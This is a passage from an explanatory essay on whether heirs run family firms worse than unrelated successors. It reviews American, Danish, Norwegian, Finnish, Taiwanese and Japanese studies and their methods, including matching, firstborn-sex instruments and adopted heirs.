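Ward counted continued family ownership, so selling a thriving company for a good price counted as a loss, just as bankruptcy did. If Marta's children sold the pump company for twice its market value and the buyer kept the factory open, the company would still not count as a survivor. This makes sense for a study of dynastic control, because the family no longer decides what the company does, but it is misleading as a measure of how well heirs manage.

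The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how long other firms last. If firms dropped out at a constant rate, 13% remaining after sixty years implies a loss of about 3.3% a year. At the yearly rates of change in control that ECGI found among private European firms, about 3% of family-owned firms would stay in the same hands for sixty years, but only about one in 10,000 of those controlled by financial institutions. Part of that gap arises because private equity funds buy companies in order to sell them. ECGI and Ward also measured different things. Still, these figures don't suggest that families lose control unusually fast.

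### Why these comparisons can mislead

Survivorship bias arises when a sample includes only the cases that lasted. Suppose ten pump makers pass to heirs. Five keep earning a 14% operating return on assets (OROA), while the other five fall to 4% and close within ten years. A researcher who studies the remaining firms after that will find an average OROA of 14%, although the average across all ten just after the handovers was 9%.

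The same problem affects founders, perhaps more severely. Most new companies never come close to joining the Fortune 500, so a founder who runs a Fortune 500 company is a rare success. An heir may run a company that joined the list decades ago and has declined slowly since. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates what a typical firm loses when its founder leaves.

Age also complicates the comparison. Founder-run firms are mostly young, and investors pay more for young firms because they expect growth. *The Family Behind the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and Wolfenzon, 2005) cites earlier research in which family management had a positive effect in young firms but was associated with worse performance in old ones. Villalonga and Amit adjusted for age and sales growth, and their results also held when they left out technology firms, whose share prices rose sharply in the late 1990s. But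 no founder still runs a company after 100 years, so statistical adjustment cannot make up for the lack of founder-run firms as old as the oldest heir-run ones.

A weak firm may also end up with an heir in charge because talented managers have other offers and buyers don't want it, while a daughter may feel obliged to take over. Villalonga and Amit found some evidence for this. Among firms whose families held extra votes, those with an heir as chief executive tended to have had low valuations beforehand. The two also note that families sometimes return to the top job because a hired chief executive has failed, as William Clay Ford Jr. did at Ford.

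The bias could run the other way if families keep their best firms and sell the rest. Villalonga and Amit tried to correct for both possibilities with a statistical model of how families choose, and the estimated harm from heirs became much larger. For heir-run firms with extra family votes, they estimated that family control lowered the ratio by 3.09. Those firms had an average ratio of 1.75, so the model implies an average of 4.84 without the family, which is hard to believe because it is far above even the average for founder-run firms. When they instead relied on changes within the same firm, the estimated effect of heirs was close to zero, but only 21 firms in the sample had switched between family and non-family status. Causal estimates need many more handovers, and some reason for choosing an heir that is unrelated to the firm's prior performance.

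## Studies that follow firms through a succession

Comparing each firm's profits before and after it changes chief executive removes the effect of anything about the firm that stays fixed, such as a patent or a famous brand. Suppose one pump maker owns a valuable patent and earns an 18% operating return on assets (OROA) whoever runs it, while another has no patent and earns 8%. If a founder runs the first and an heir runs the second, comparing the two in a single year makes the heir look like a poor manager. But the patent raises the first firm's profits equally before and after a succession, so it doesn't affect the change that researchers measure.

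Comparing a firm before and after a succession does not remove the effects of other events that coincide with the handover. A board may hire an outsider because the firm is in trouble, and profits may then recover whoever is in charge. A founder may wait for good times before handing over to a daughter. Pérez-González addressed this problem by matching American firms with others that had performed similarly, while Bennedsen and colleagues used a chance event in Danish families, the sex of the departing chief executive's first child.

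### American heirs and unrelated successors

Pérez-González started with 4,668 listed American companies outside finance and utilities. He kept those that dated from before 1971, had a large shareholder or signs of family involvement, and changed chief executive between 1980 and 2001. This left 335 successions. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related to the previous one, to the founder or to a large shareholder. Most of the 213 unrelated successors already worked for the company. He compared each firm's average OROA in the three years after the handover with its average in the three years before. He left out the handover year because new chief executives sometimes shift losses into it to make later years look better.

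The two groups of firms looked alike beforehand, with almost the same average OROA and market-to-book ratio.

The matching accounts for regression to the mean. Suppose Marta Velde's pump company beats its industry by three percentage points in the year before she retires, but by only one point under her son Jonas. Pérez-González would look at other companies that beat their industries by about three points that year. If the typical one later beat its industry by two points, a one-point decline was to be expected at Marta's firm anyway, and only the other point is attributed to Jonas. In practice, he sorted listed companies into ten groups by their performance relative to their industry and subtracted its group's median from each firm's performance.

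| Successor | Successions | Change in OROA, unadjusted (points) | Change in OROA, matched (points) | Change in market-to-book ratio, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 213 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| All heirs | 122 | −1.9 | −0.6 | +0.01 |
| Heirs from selective colleges | 68 | About 0 | +1.0 | +0.13 |
| Other heirs | 54 | −4.3 | −2.6 | −0.13 |

With or without matching, firms under heirs ended up about two points behind those under unrelated successors in OROA, which is the 14% shortfall. Their market-to-book ratio fell behind by 0.24, or 16%. But matching changes where the gap comes from. In the unadjusted figures, profits fell under heirs and hardly changed under unrelated successors. When firms are compared with similar companies, those under heirs roughly kept pace, and most of the gap came from gains under unrelated successors.

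### What an heir's college predicted

Pérez-González also looked up where each chief executive had gone to college. He counted a college as selective if it was one of the 189 that a 1980 guide rated "very competitive" or higher. This standard was not high, since these colleges mainly considered applicants from the top half of their high school class, but only 68 of the 122 heirs had attended one.

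The other 54 heirs account for the whole shortfall. Their firms' OROA and market-to-book ratios ended up about 25% lower than those of firms with unrelated successors, and OROA fell in 40 of the 54 firms. Heirs from selective colleges did about as well as unrelated successors once he adjusted for size, ownership and earlier performance. He counted eight heirs whose college was foreign or unreported among the 54, but the result does not depend on them.

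The teaching at less selective colleges is unlikely to explain the heirs' weaker results, because unrelated chief executives who had attended such colleges did well. Boards could judge those executives by their careers, whereas some of the heirs had probably never had to compete for a job.

This pattern fits a lack of talent better than the Carnegie conjecture, since heirs from selective colleges did not underperform. But getting into such a college takes effort as well as talent, and Pérez-González accepts that he cannot tell whether the weaker heirs lacked talent or effort.

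The accounts give some idea of what went wrong. Relative to other heirs' firms, the cost of goods sold at firms led by the 54 rose by about three cents per dollar of sales, and annual sales growth slowed by about seven percentage points. There was little sign that the heirs were giving up profit now to earn more later. They did not clearly raise spending on research, though he had research figures for only 188 firms. Investors would also have had reason to value such a strategy, but the firms' market-to-book ratio fell behind too.

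Pérez-González found that heirs from the third or a later generation did worse than second-generation heirs, by 2.2 percentage points of operating return on assets (OROA). Villalonga and Amit, who looked at market valuations, found that the second generation did worst. Pérez-González's sample had only about 40 later-generation heirs, so the result is weak evidence that family firms do steadily worse with each generation.

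### Share prices and the limits of the American sample

A share price can move as soon as investors learn who will take over. To isolate the effect of that news, Pérez-González estimated how each company's shares would have moved with the market anyway and subtracted that from the actual change. Over the few days around the announcement, shares gained 1.7% when a firm named an unrelated successor and lost 0.2% when it named an heir, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the difference came from a few large gains, mainly among the 40 firms that hired someone from outside the company, whose shares rose by 4.8%.

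Over the next three years, shares in firms with unrelated successors earned 18% to 29% more than expected, depending on the model. Shares in firms that heirs took over showed no clear gain or loss. Neither result is much evidence about the successors themselves. If investors have long expected the founder's son to take over, the share price already reflects that, and the announcement should not move it. Investors may also take the hiring of an outsider as a sign that the board is ready to make changes, which could raise the price regardless of whom the board hires.

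The sample has gaps too. A firm had to be publicly traded in 1994 to be included, so a company that an heir ruined in the 1980s would be missing. The companies were also large, with average assets of $1.3 billion. Most importantly, matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. If families appoint heirs when they privately expect a difficult few years, the heirs will appear to have caused the difficulties.

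Results from smaller samples are even less certain. Pérez-González describes a 1999 Canadian study by Brian Smith and Ben Amoako-Adu of 124 changes in senior management at family-controlled firms. Only 49 involved the chief executive, and a relative took over in 18. Share prices fell when family appointments were announced but later did better than under external managers. The median return on assets, however, was lower under family managers. These mixed results make it hard to tell which kind of successor was better.

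### A natural lottery in Denmark

The ideal experiment would pick successors by lottery. Bennedsen and colleagues approximated this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child as an instrumental variable, meaning a chance factor that affects who takes over. The method works only if the child's sex does not affect the firm's performance in any other way.

Danish families were clearly not choosing successors at random. Relatives took over in 1,776 of the 5,334 successions, and those firms had been more profitable beforehand, with an operating return on assets of 7.4% against 6.1%. They were also tiny compared with the American companies, with average assets of about $1.4 million. In a simple before-and-after comparison, relatives did 1.4 percentage points worse than unrelated successors, but that gap could be due as much to which firms they took over as to who was in charge.

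The method has five steps:

1. Take the 4,692 successions in which the departing chief executive had children, and split them by whether the eldest was a boy or a girl. More than 80% of these births happened before 1980, when parents could rarely learn a child's sex in advance.
2. Check that the child's sex affects who takes over. A relative succeeded in 29.4% of cases when the eldest was a girl and 39.0% when it was a boy, a difference of 9.6 percentage points.
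3. Check that the firms and families were otherwise alike. OROA before the handover was 6.9% with a firstborn girl and 6.6% with a firstborn boy, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups had an average of 2.2 children and the same divorce rate.
4. Compare what happened to profits in the two groups, whoever took over.
5. Divide the difference in profits by the difference in family succession.

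The division is needed because, at most firms, a firstborn son makes no difference to whether a relative takes over. A relative takes over in 294 of every 1,000 firms with a firstborn girl and 390 of every 1,000 with a firstborn boy, so the boys account for 96 extra family successions. If each of those 96 firms lost four points of OROA as a result, the average loss across all 1,000 firms would be 96 × 4 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.4 points.

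Bennedsen and colleagues actually found a gap of 0.8 to 1.2 points, two to three times as large. Dividing that gap by 0.096 gives a loss of roughly 8 to 12.5 points per family succession. Their own estimates using the firstborn's sex, which adjust for other differences, range from about 9 to 12.6 points. Their headline figure of "at least four percentage points" is therefore cautious.

The larger estimates are hard to take at face value. Average OROA in these firms was only 6.7%, so a loss of nine points would more than eliminate the typical firm's operating profit. The estimate of about nine points is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 16 points.

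### Deaths, bankruptcies and skilled industries

Chief executives can choose when to retire, and they may choose differently when a son could succeed them. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore looked at chief executives who died in the year of the handover, since people rarely choose when they die. Using these deaths as the instrument instead of the child's sex, they estimated a loss of 3.7 points. This test has its own weakness, because a death can damage a firm in other ways, for example by breaking off relationships with customers. The researchers also applied the firstborn test to the 447 successions that followed a death. The estimated loss was nearly 15 points, but with so few cases it was too imprecise to rule out no loss.

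Other checks also suggest that the loss at the handover was real. Firms with firstborn sons were not already declining before the handover, and they did not recover later. The loss was about as large in firms with a formal board of directors, where a relative would find it harder to hide profits or divert them to the family. It was also about as large when a member of the old chief executive's family stayed on the board, which suggests that the gains under unrelated successors did not simply come from selling the firm to a better-run company.

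The estimated losses were larger where one would expect management to matter most, at about 12 points in fast-growing industries and nearly 16 in industries with highly educated workers. In industries where family succession was common, the estimate was about 5 points and could have been due to chance. These figures are too imprecise to establish that the industries differ, but the pattern makes sense, since a family bakery may need less specialised management than a software company.

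Family chief executives might also accept lower profits in exchange for safety. If so, their firms should fail less often. Bennedsen and colleagues found no sign that they did in the three years after the handover. Among the less profitable half of firms, bankruptcy or liquidation was about 17 percentage points more likely when a relative took over, though this result falls short of the usual standard of evidence.

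### Could a firstborn son matter in some other way?

Dividing by 0.096 multiplies any error by about ten. If having a firstborn son lowered the change in a firm's OROA by 0.2 points for a reason unrelated to the successor, the estimate would overstate the harm from family succession by about two points. The method therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a firstborn son affects the firm only by making a family succession more likely.

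Japanese evidence challenges that assumption. *No Successor, No Success?* (Kodama, Murakami and Tanaka, 2021) surveyed small-business owners who were still years from retirement. The main sample was 4,534 male owners, who were about 47 on average and whose eldest children were about 14. Owners with a firstborn son were more likely to expect a child to take over, and that expectation appears to have made them run the business better. They chose better suppliers, made operations more efficient and invested more in information technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in the expectation of family succession raised profit margins by 37%.

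If the same thing happened in Denmark, it could distort the comparison in either direction. Marta might work harder for ten years because she expects Jonas to succeed her, and lift OROA from 12% to 14%. If the benefit of her extra effort ends when she leaves, OROA falls back to 12% and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the drop to Jonas. If she spent those years building a better factory instead, the factory might keep OROA high despite his mistakes.

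But the Danish firms show no sign of such an effect. Those with a firstborn son were no larger or more profitable just before the handover than those with a firstborn daughter. The settings also differ, since many of the Japanese businesses had no employees and the custom of passing a business to the eldest son is stronger in Japan. Kodama and colleagues also have to make a similar assumption, that a son raises profits only by changing what his father expects. They got similar results for owners with small children, which rules out sons helping in the business as the explanation, but a father might work harder after the birth of a son for other reasons.

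If the Japanese result is right, it also counts in favour of dynastic control. The prospect of an heir may improve a firm for decades before the heir takes over, and a study that starts three years before the handover does not count that improvement as a benefit of family control.

Domnisoru and Miller (2025), in *Planning for Family Succession*, found two further routes in Finnish records. Self-employed parents had about 2.6% more children if their eldest was a girl, twice the difference among employees, which suggests that some kept trying for a son. Self-employed parents also gave sons more experience in the family's line of work than they gave daughters. Family size does not seem to matter in Denmark, where both groups had the same number of children. Training is harder to rule out. Sons who have prepared for the job since childhood may be better than the typical heir, so the Danish estimate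 would understate the usual harm if they are.

The Danish sample may also be biased because it includes only firms that lasted long enough to record results under a new chief executive. Owners may hand a struggling firm to a son but close it if they have a daughter instead. In the sample, struggling firms would then be more common among owners with firstborn sons. Boys made up 52.8% of the firstborns, slightly more than the usual 51% or so. Chance could explain the excess, but so could closures by owners without a son.

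### Which families the Danish estimate describes

The Danish estimate describes only about 10 of every 100 departing chief executives with children, those who would be followed by a relative if their eldest child were a boy but not if the eldest were a girl. Of the rest, about 29 would be followed by a relative and about 61 by someone unrelated, whatever the eldest child's sex. These figures assume that no family prefers daughters.

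Bennedsen and colleagues checked whether the heirs in these firms were unusually weak. Of the firstborn sons who took over, 27% had attended college, compared with 28% of other family successors and 45% of unrelated successors. The sons' experience was also similar to that of other family successors. By these measures, the heirs who owed their jobs to their sex do not look much worse than other family successors, though education and job titles capture only part of what makes a good manager.

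The more serious gap is that the estimate does not cover the 29, who are the most dynastic families. A family set on keeping the job would appoint a daughter, a nephew or a son-in-law if it had no son, so the sex of the eldest child would never change its decision. These families may have spent longer preparing their successors, or they may care so much about keeping control that they accept almost anyone, and the Danish method cannot show which is true.

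Heirs seem more likely than not to have reduced profits in the families covered. A loss of one to four points is more believable than nine or more, since the simple comparison gives 1.4 and the test using deaths gives 3.7.

### Later evidence from other countries

Domnisoru and Miller's results for Finnish firms conflict with the Danish ones. They found no systematic shortfall when a departing chief executive's own child took over, but found one when another relative did. The large Danish estimates are also about children, even though only 863 of that study's 1,776 family successors were children. They rely on the sex of the eldest child, which changed how often a child took over but had no clear effect on how often other relatives did. The mix of successors in the Danish study therefore doesn't explain the conflict.

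In Finland, the departing chief executive was on average about 45 when a relative other than a child took over, and about 62 when a child did. A child usually succeeds a parent who is retiring, while a 45-year-old may leave because of a problem that also hurts the firm. In businesses too small to have a board or a chief executive, passing the work to a relative was associated with more sales, assets and employees.

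Hsu, Yang and Lu (2025), in *Post-Succession Performance of Family Firms and Its Determinants*, object to comparing heirs with unrelated successors at all. Boards often bring in an outsider after a period of poor performance, whereas families are slower to remove one of their own for poor results. Outsiders therefore start from a low point and tend to look good afterwards. Pérez-González's matching removes some of this advantage, but only to the extent that the firm's trouble showed up in past profits.

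Hsu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing Taiwanese firms that went through 172 family successions between 2000 and 2017 with similar firms in the same industry that had no succession at the time. Over the next three years, shareholders earned 36.5% in the succession firms and 45.4% in the matched firms. This 8.9-point gap is only weak evidence of a difference, because gaps of this size would arise by chance somewhat more often than researchers usually accept. The study also compares handing over to a relative with not handing over at all, but an aging founder can't put off the choice forever, and an unrelated successor might have done just as badly.

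The heir's education mattered in Taiwan, as it had in the United States. Firms whose heirs held a master's degree from one of the world's top 100 universities kept up with their matched firms, while the rest fell 16.3 points behind. As in Finland, sons, daughters and grandchildren did better over three years than nephews, nieces and other relatives.

But Hsu and colleagues give part of the credit to the firm, comparing the heir to a jockey and the business to a horse. Firms that had been less profitable than their industry before the handover fell 10.7 points behind their matched firms, while more profitable ones fell 6.9 points behind. That difference is small and could be due to chance, but earlier profitability still predicted better returns after the researchers adjusted for the heir's education and other factors. A strong business can apparently do well for some time under a mediocre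 heir, so a few good years are weak evidence of the heir's ability.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Domnisoru and Miller cite a 2016 study by Bach that found no harm from family chief executives in Sweden. They also cite Norwegian research in which the harm came mostly from sons who had never worked outside the family firm. Mehrotra found that heirs' firms in Japan did better than non-family firms, especially if the heir was adopted.

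Heirs might do harm through the people they hire. Tsoutsoura (2025) compared the measured IQ of new employees before and after successions and found that it fell by about one point when a relative took over. With the sex of the eldest child as an instrument, the estimated drop was four to five points. As in Denmark, the instrumented estimate is several times larger than the simple comparison. This may mean that simple comparisons hide much of the damage, or that firstborn sons affect firms in some way these studies have missed.

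### What a measure of profit leaves out

None of these measures shows why profits changed. Suppose keeping Marta's old factory open costs her company €2 million a year more than moving production elsewhere. The company already had that extra cost under Marta, so if Jonas keeps the factory open, the company's OROA will not change. If a professional CEO took over instead and closed it, OROA would rise by two percentage points on assets of €100 million. A before-and-after comparison would then put Jonas two points behind the professional, about the average gap in the American study, even if they were equally good managers.

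This possibility matters because, after matching, most of the American gap came from gains under unrelated successors. The same was true in Denmark once Bennedsen and colleagues adjusted their simple comparison for industry. Industry-adjusted OROA stayed about level in firms taken over by relatives and rose by 1.3 points in the others. Those gains could have come from better management or from breaking an implicit contract with workers or suppliers.

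Pérez-González tested for broken promises by looking at the number of employees relative to assets and at sales of property and equipment. Unrelated successors were no more likely than heirs to shed workers or sell assets. This is good evidence that mass layoffs were not the main source of the unrelated successors' higher profits. But a company can employ the same number of people and still move every job to another town, cut wages, press its suppliers for lower prices or, as Ines did, start charging village clinics the full price.

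The rising costs under heirs from less selective colleges could have more than one explanation, for the same reason. The cost of goods sold includes factory wages and payments to suppliers, so it would rise if an heir bought badly, but also if he refused to push for lower prices from a supplier his mother had worked with for thirty years. The slower growth in sales makes poor management the likelier explanation in most of these firms.

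## How heirs are chosen and prepared, and how they manage

Profits can fall behind under an heir, and studies suggest that much of the gap depends on how families choose and prepare their heirs. A firm's accounts may not explain the gap, so these studies include other details, such as where the heir worked before taking over and what changed in the firm afterwards.

### How parents choose among their children

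Many parents seem to favour one child long before they retire. Domnisoru and Miller found that the sons of Finnish chief executives were ahead of their sisters in shareholdings and board seats well before the handover. Four years beforehand, the daughters of family-business chief executives earned 27% less than their brothers, compared with a pay gap of 16% between men and women in Finland as a whole. Daughters' earnings rose by 15% after they became chief executive, while sons gained little because they were already well paid.

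Daughters were less likely than sons to take over unless their mother ran the firm and most workers in its industry were women. Their disadvantage was greater in families that appeared to have kept having children until they had a son. Entrepreneurs in industries dominated by men were also less likely to adopt girls.

Sons are also the most common heirs in Norway. In *Underperformance in Family Successions*, Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson (2025) counted 901 sons and 212 daughters among 1,589 relatives who took over family firms there.

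Passing over daughters shrinks an already small pool of heirs. In the earlier example with a parent-child correlation of 0.5, the most able of Marta Velde's three children averaged about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability. If Marta has one son and two daughters and considers only the son, she should expect an heir 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The loss may be larger in practice, because Domnisoru and Miller found that daughters had more education than sons and more experience outside the family firm. In Norway, heirs with outside experience did much better than those without it.

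### Heirs who had worked elsewhere

Kustec and colleagues compared 2,372 Norwegian family firms that changed chief executive between 2005 and 2010 with firms whose own successions came at least six years later. The departing chief executive's family had to own at least 33.4% of the shares, enough to block major decisions under Norwegian law, before and after the handover. This rule excluded sales of the firm, which would otherwise have looked like handovers to professional chief executives. Most of the firms were small, and the average firm had ten employees.

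Relatives took over in 67% of these firms. Kustec and colleagues call a relative an inside heir if he or she was working in the firm or sitting on its board three years before the year of the handover, and an outside heir otherwise. Inside heirs made up 74% of the heirs. On average, inside sons took over at about 38 and outside sons at about 35. Fewer than one in five outside sons had ever worked full-time in the family firm.

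Kustec and colleagues estimate that at least 45% of inside heirs had never worked full-time outside the family firm. The figure is uncertain because the employment records start in 2000 and miss earlier jobs. Among inside heirs who took over between 2011 and 2016, whose records cover more of their careers, about 40% had no outside job. They expect this share to be higher among heirs who took over earlier, because outside experience was becoming more common.

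The table shows how OROA changed from the five years before a succession to the five years after it, relative to the comparison firms.

| Successor | Successions | Change in OROA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 783 | +1.3 |
| All heirs | 1,589 | +0.2 |
| Inside heirs | 1,170 | −0.4 |
| Outside heirs | 419 | +2.1 |
| Inside heirs who were firstborn sons | 497 | −0.1 |
| Outside heirs who were firstborn sons | 151 | +2.8 |

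As a group, heirs fell 1.1 points behind unrelated successors, close to the 1.4-point gap in the simple Danish comparison. But inside heirs account for the whole gap. Outside heirs did slightly better than unrelated successors, though that difference could be due to chance. Inside heirs trailed outside heirs by 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the firms' average OROA of 12%.

The results for firstborn sons help test the idea that heirs do badly because families have so few candidates. A family that always picks the eldest son has only one candidate, whether or not he has worked elsewhere. If the lack of candidates explained the gap, firstborn sons who had worked elsewhere should do about as badly as those who hadn't. Instead, they did about three points better.

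Outside heirs took over firms that had been less profitable beforehand, with an OROA of about 10% against 12% for those of inside heirs. Low profits often rebound, so these firms might have been about to recover anyway. But their profits were not already rising before the handover. When Kustec and colleagues repeated the analysis as if each succession had happened three or four years earlier, they found no clear gap.

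They also looked, as the Danish study had, at firms whose chief executive had died before the handover. OROA fell by 3.2 points under inside heirs and rose by 1.3 points under outside heirs. The estimate of the rise is imprecise because only 47 of these firms had an outside heir, but the direction matches the main result.

### Experience or talent

Outside heirs may do better because of what they learn elsewhere. Their previous employers had 23 workers on average, compared with about eight in the family firms they took over. A firm's assets grew by about 19% relative to the comparison firms under outside heirs, but shrank slightly under inside heirs. Outside heirs also borrowed more and lost more of the existing managers and workers.

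Among sons, each additional outside employer was associated with a 0.65-point higher OROA. Adjusting for the number of outside employers reduced the gap between inside and outside sons from 2.2 points to 1.7, and adjusting for years spent outside the firm reduced it to 1.4. Kustec and colleagues take this as support for the value of experience. Most of the original gap remains unexplained, though what remains is no longer statistically clear. University degrees and earlier jobs as chief executive explained almost none of the gap.

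Heirs who worked elsewhere may instead have been more talented to begin with. An able daughter may get good offers from other companies while her less able brother stays at the family firm. Kustec and colleagues accept they cannot rule this out. To settle the question, researchers would need a group of heirs who worked elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their talent.

If experience makes the difference, Marta could improve Jonas's chances by sending him to work for another manufacturer for ten years. If talent does, those years would not make him a better manager, but she could learn from his record there that he was the wrong choice. Either way, an outside job gives parents information about an heir that they might not get at home. Selective colleges may do the same, since American heirs who had attended one also kept up with unrelated successors.

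### What inside heirs may absorb

Kustec and colleagues suggest that inside heirs absorb their parents' beliefs about how to run the business and then find it hard to run it differently. They cite a model by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which people who share beliefs become better at what they already do but experiment less. In a summary for ECGI, they add that joining the firm early can strengthen an heir's commitment to the family's values.

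This is their interpretation, not something they measured. Norwegian registers cover jobs, shareholdings and profits, but not what anyone believes.

If they are right, a founder who wants an heir to be both capable and faithful faces a difficult choice. Suppose Jonas joins the pump company at 22. His mother teaches him that village clinics pay cost price and that a sensible pump maker keeps a year's stock of parts. He follows both rules throughout his career, although the second wastes money. Ines spends the same years at a larger manufacturer, where she learns to manage with a month's stock. She may also learn that a company should charge whatever its customers will pay.

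Heirs can learn business judgements and moral commitments separately. Ines might learn a better way to manage stock at another firm and still keep her mother's promise to sell to clinics at cost, since a child could pick up that kind of commitment at home without ever working in the factory. The higher staff turnover under outside heirs suggests that they are more willing to break with the past, but the figures do not show whether workers left by choice.

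### How heirs' firms organise work

Scur and Lemos (2019), in *The Ties That Bind*, studied everyday management using the World Management Survey. Its interviewers ask factory managers open questions about 18 practices, covering how the firm monitors operations, sets targets and manages staff. Analysts then score each practice from 1 to 5. A high score means the firm uses practices that, on average, raise productivity.

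Scur and Lemos combined these scores with data on who had run each firm and how many sons and daughters the departing chief executive had. Their main sample was 912 manufacturers in 13 European and Latin American countries. Each firm had been handed over by a founder or family chief executive, to a relative in 732 cases and to somebody unrelated in 180.

Scur and Lemos used the sex of the children as an instrumental variable, as the Danish study had. Because many of these families were large, they looked at whether the chief executive had at least one son, adjusting for the total number of children. Having a son made a family succession about 30 percentage points more likely. From this, they estimated that a family succession lowered the firm's management score by 0.96 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

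The direction of this result is more certain than its size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.8 standard deviations. Using the sex of the first child instead lowered the estimate to 0.53, which could have been due to chance. In a simple comparison, heirs' firms scored 0.23 standard deviations below firms with many small shareholders. As in Denmark, the estimate that relies on children's sex is several times larger than the simple one. An earlier version of the study, which Scur describes, covered 810 firms and found a drop of 0.8 standard deviations.

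Scur and Lemos also considered whether founders who are determined to have a male heir put more effort into the business, which could distort the estimate. For some firms, they had scores from before and after the founder left. Under the founder, firms that later went to an heir scored about the same as those that went to an unrelated successor. Scores then rose more than twice as much under unrelated successors as under heirs. This gives no sign that founders with an heir in mind had managed their firms differently.

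Scur and Lemos did not observe the productivity loss of about 10% directly. They calculated it by multiplying the drop in management score by the gain that better management usually brings. In their own data, a score one standard deviation higher goes with about 6% more sales from the same workers and equipment, or about 9% in family firms. At those rates, a drop of 0.96 standard deviations implies a loss of between 5% and 8%, so 10% is on the high side. An experiment in India found a larger gain, a 17% rise in productivity in the first year after firms adopted practices of this kind. If the simple gap of 0.23 is closer to the truth, the loss would be only 1% to 2% on Scur and Lemos's figures.

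### Why an heir might choose not to monitor workers

Managers' education and their own ratings of the firm explained little of the gap in scores between heirs' firms and others. On average, 55% of managers in firms that went to relatives had a degree, compared with 67% in the others. The finding is some evidence against the idea that heirs' firms score badly because the people in charge lack skill or don't realise that the firm is poorly run.

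Managers worked about 48 hours a week in both kinds of firm, so shorter hours don't explain it either. These figures cover managers in general, so they don't test the Carnegie conjecture about heirs.

Scur and Lemos propose another explanation, based on implicit contracts with workers. In their model, some employees work hard only if the boss can see how much they do, while others never work hard. A monitoring system shows which employees are which, but it is worth having only if the boss is willing to discipline or dismiss people. An heir who has inherited a promise of secure jobs finds that harder.

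Suppose a monitoring system for Marta's factory would cost €200,000 a year and raise annual profits by €1 million before that cost, because workers who could do better would stop slacking. Disciplining the rest would cost €300,000 a year in disputes with the union. A professional CEO who cared only about the company's profits would install the system for the remaining €500,000 gain. But if Jonas installed it, he would also break his family's promise to people he has known since childhood. If avoiding that is worth €600,000 a year to him, he is better off without the system.

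In this account, the heir can be as capable as the professional CEO, but keeping a promise lowers both his management score and the firm's profits.

Some suggestive evidence indicates that heirs monitor workers less to protect the family's reputation. A family whose name is on the firm has more reputation to lose, so its heirs should monitor less. Scur and Lemos found lower management scores in heirs' firms that carried the family name than in those that didn't, though the difference falls slightly short of statistical significance. In Brazil, heirs' firms without the family name dismissed more workers after the 2009 recession, while dismissals barely changed at those with it. In industries with stronger unions, firms had weaker systems for managing staff, whether or not an heir was in charge.

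Families that put their name on a firm may differ from others in many ways, so these patterns could have other causes. Heirs' firms were also about as far behind in setting targets and running operations as in rewarding and disciplining staff, although the model seems to predict that they would be furthest behind in rewards and discipline. Promises to workers may therefore explain part of the gap, and habit or lack of skill may explain the rest.

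If the account is even partly right, some of what the survey counts as poor management is an heir keeping a founder's promise. Marta might therefore be content with a lower score, although her promise would protect people who do little work as well as those who stayed out of loyalty.

### Adopted heirs in Japan

A family can widen its small pool of heirs by bringing in a capable adult. *Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 98% of the 83,505 people adopted in Japan in 2004 were adults. In a Japanese adult adoption, the adopted person, usually a man, agrees by contract to carry on the family name in return for an inheritance. A business family can adopt a promising manager, marry him to a daughter or do both. Osamu Suzuki, who had joined the car-making family by marriage and adoption, later chose his son-in-law, Hirotaka Ono, as heir over his own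 son, saying that Ono was more capable.

Leaders outside modern Japan have also adopted their heirs. Mehrotra and colleagues point to ancient Rome, where several emperors in a row did so. That line of adopted emperors ended when Marcus Aurelius left power to his biological son Commodus, who ruled violently and was assassinated.

Mehrotra and colleagues followed 1,367 listed Japanese companies from 1962 to 2000. They grouped adopted sons and sons-in-law together as "non-blood heirs". The table shows average returns on assets and Tobin's q, the measure of market value that Villalonga and Amit used.

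| Who ran the firm | Return on assets | Tobin's q |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1% | 1.45 |
| Non-blood heir | 5.8% | 1.46 |
| Blood heir | 4.6% | 1.43 |
| Professional CEO, with the family still a large shareholder | 3.8% | 1.40 |
| No founding family in control | 4.2% | 1.37 |

After adjustment for industry, size, age and debt, firms run by non-blood heirs earned about 0.6 points more than those run by blood heirs. The non-blood heirs' firms roughly matched founder-run firms in profits and market value, though founders' firms grew faster. Blood heirs' firms had clearly higher market values than family firms with professional CEOs, but their profits were only 0.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

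Mehrotra and colleagues also compared firms' return on assets in the two years before and after 425 successions. It improved by 2.2 percentage points more under non-blood heirs than under blood heirs, and by 3.0 points more than under professional CEOs. Blood heirs did about 0.8 points better than professional CEOs, the opposite of the American and Danish results. These differences are large for firms with an average return of 4.6%, but only 42 of the successions involved a non-blood heir.

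One explanation is that the families picked more capable people. Non-blood heirs were twice as likely as blood heirs to have a degree from an elite university that admits students on merit.

Replacing weak sons also raises the average among the sons who remain. If ten families' sons would earn returns of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, their average would be 5.5%. If the two families with the weakest sons each chose a son-in-law instead, the other eight sons would average 6.5%, though none of them had improved.

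Sons may also improve if they know their father could replace them, which would counter the effect Carnegie feared. Ambitious managers have more reason to join a family firm and work hard there if they might become its heir. A non-blood heir took charge of a family shareholding worth about $87 million on average and ran the firm for about 18 years, compared with six for a professional CEO.

Mehrotra and colleagues could not determine how much each of these effects contributed. In 20 of the 42 successions to a non-blood heir, the family had no biological son to replace. Those firms did about as well as the others.

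None of this shows whether non-blood heirs kept the family's priorities. An adopted manager promises loyalty to his new family's ancestors, but he grew up in another household, so in Bisin and Verdier's model his new parents could not pass on their values to him directly when he was a child. They can, however, watch candidates at work for years and choose one who already shares those values. Mehrotra and colleagues quote a Japanese daughter facing marriage to such an heir, who thought these husbands were necessary but that, as outsiders, "they can never be fully trusted".

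### Doubts about the Japanese evidence

Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, accept that arranged marriages may have brought talent into family firms, but doubt much of the rest of Mehrotra and colleagues' analysis. They could not repeat it because Mehrotra's team did not share its data, so they worked from the published figures.

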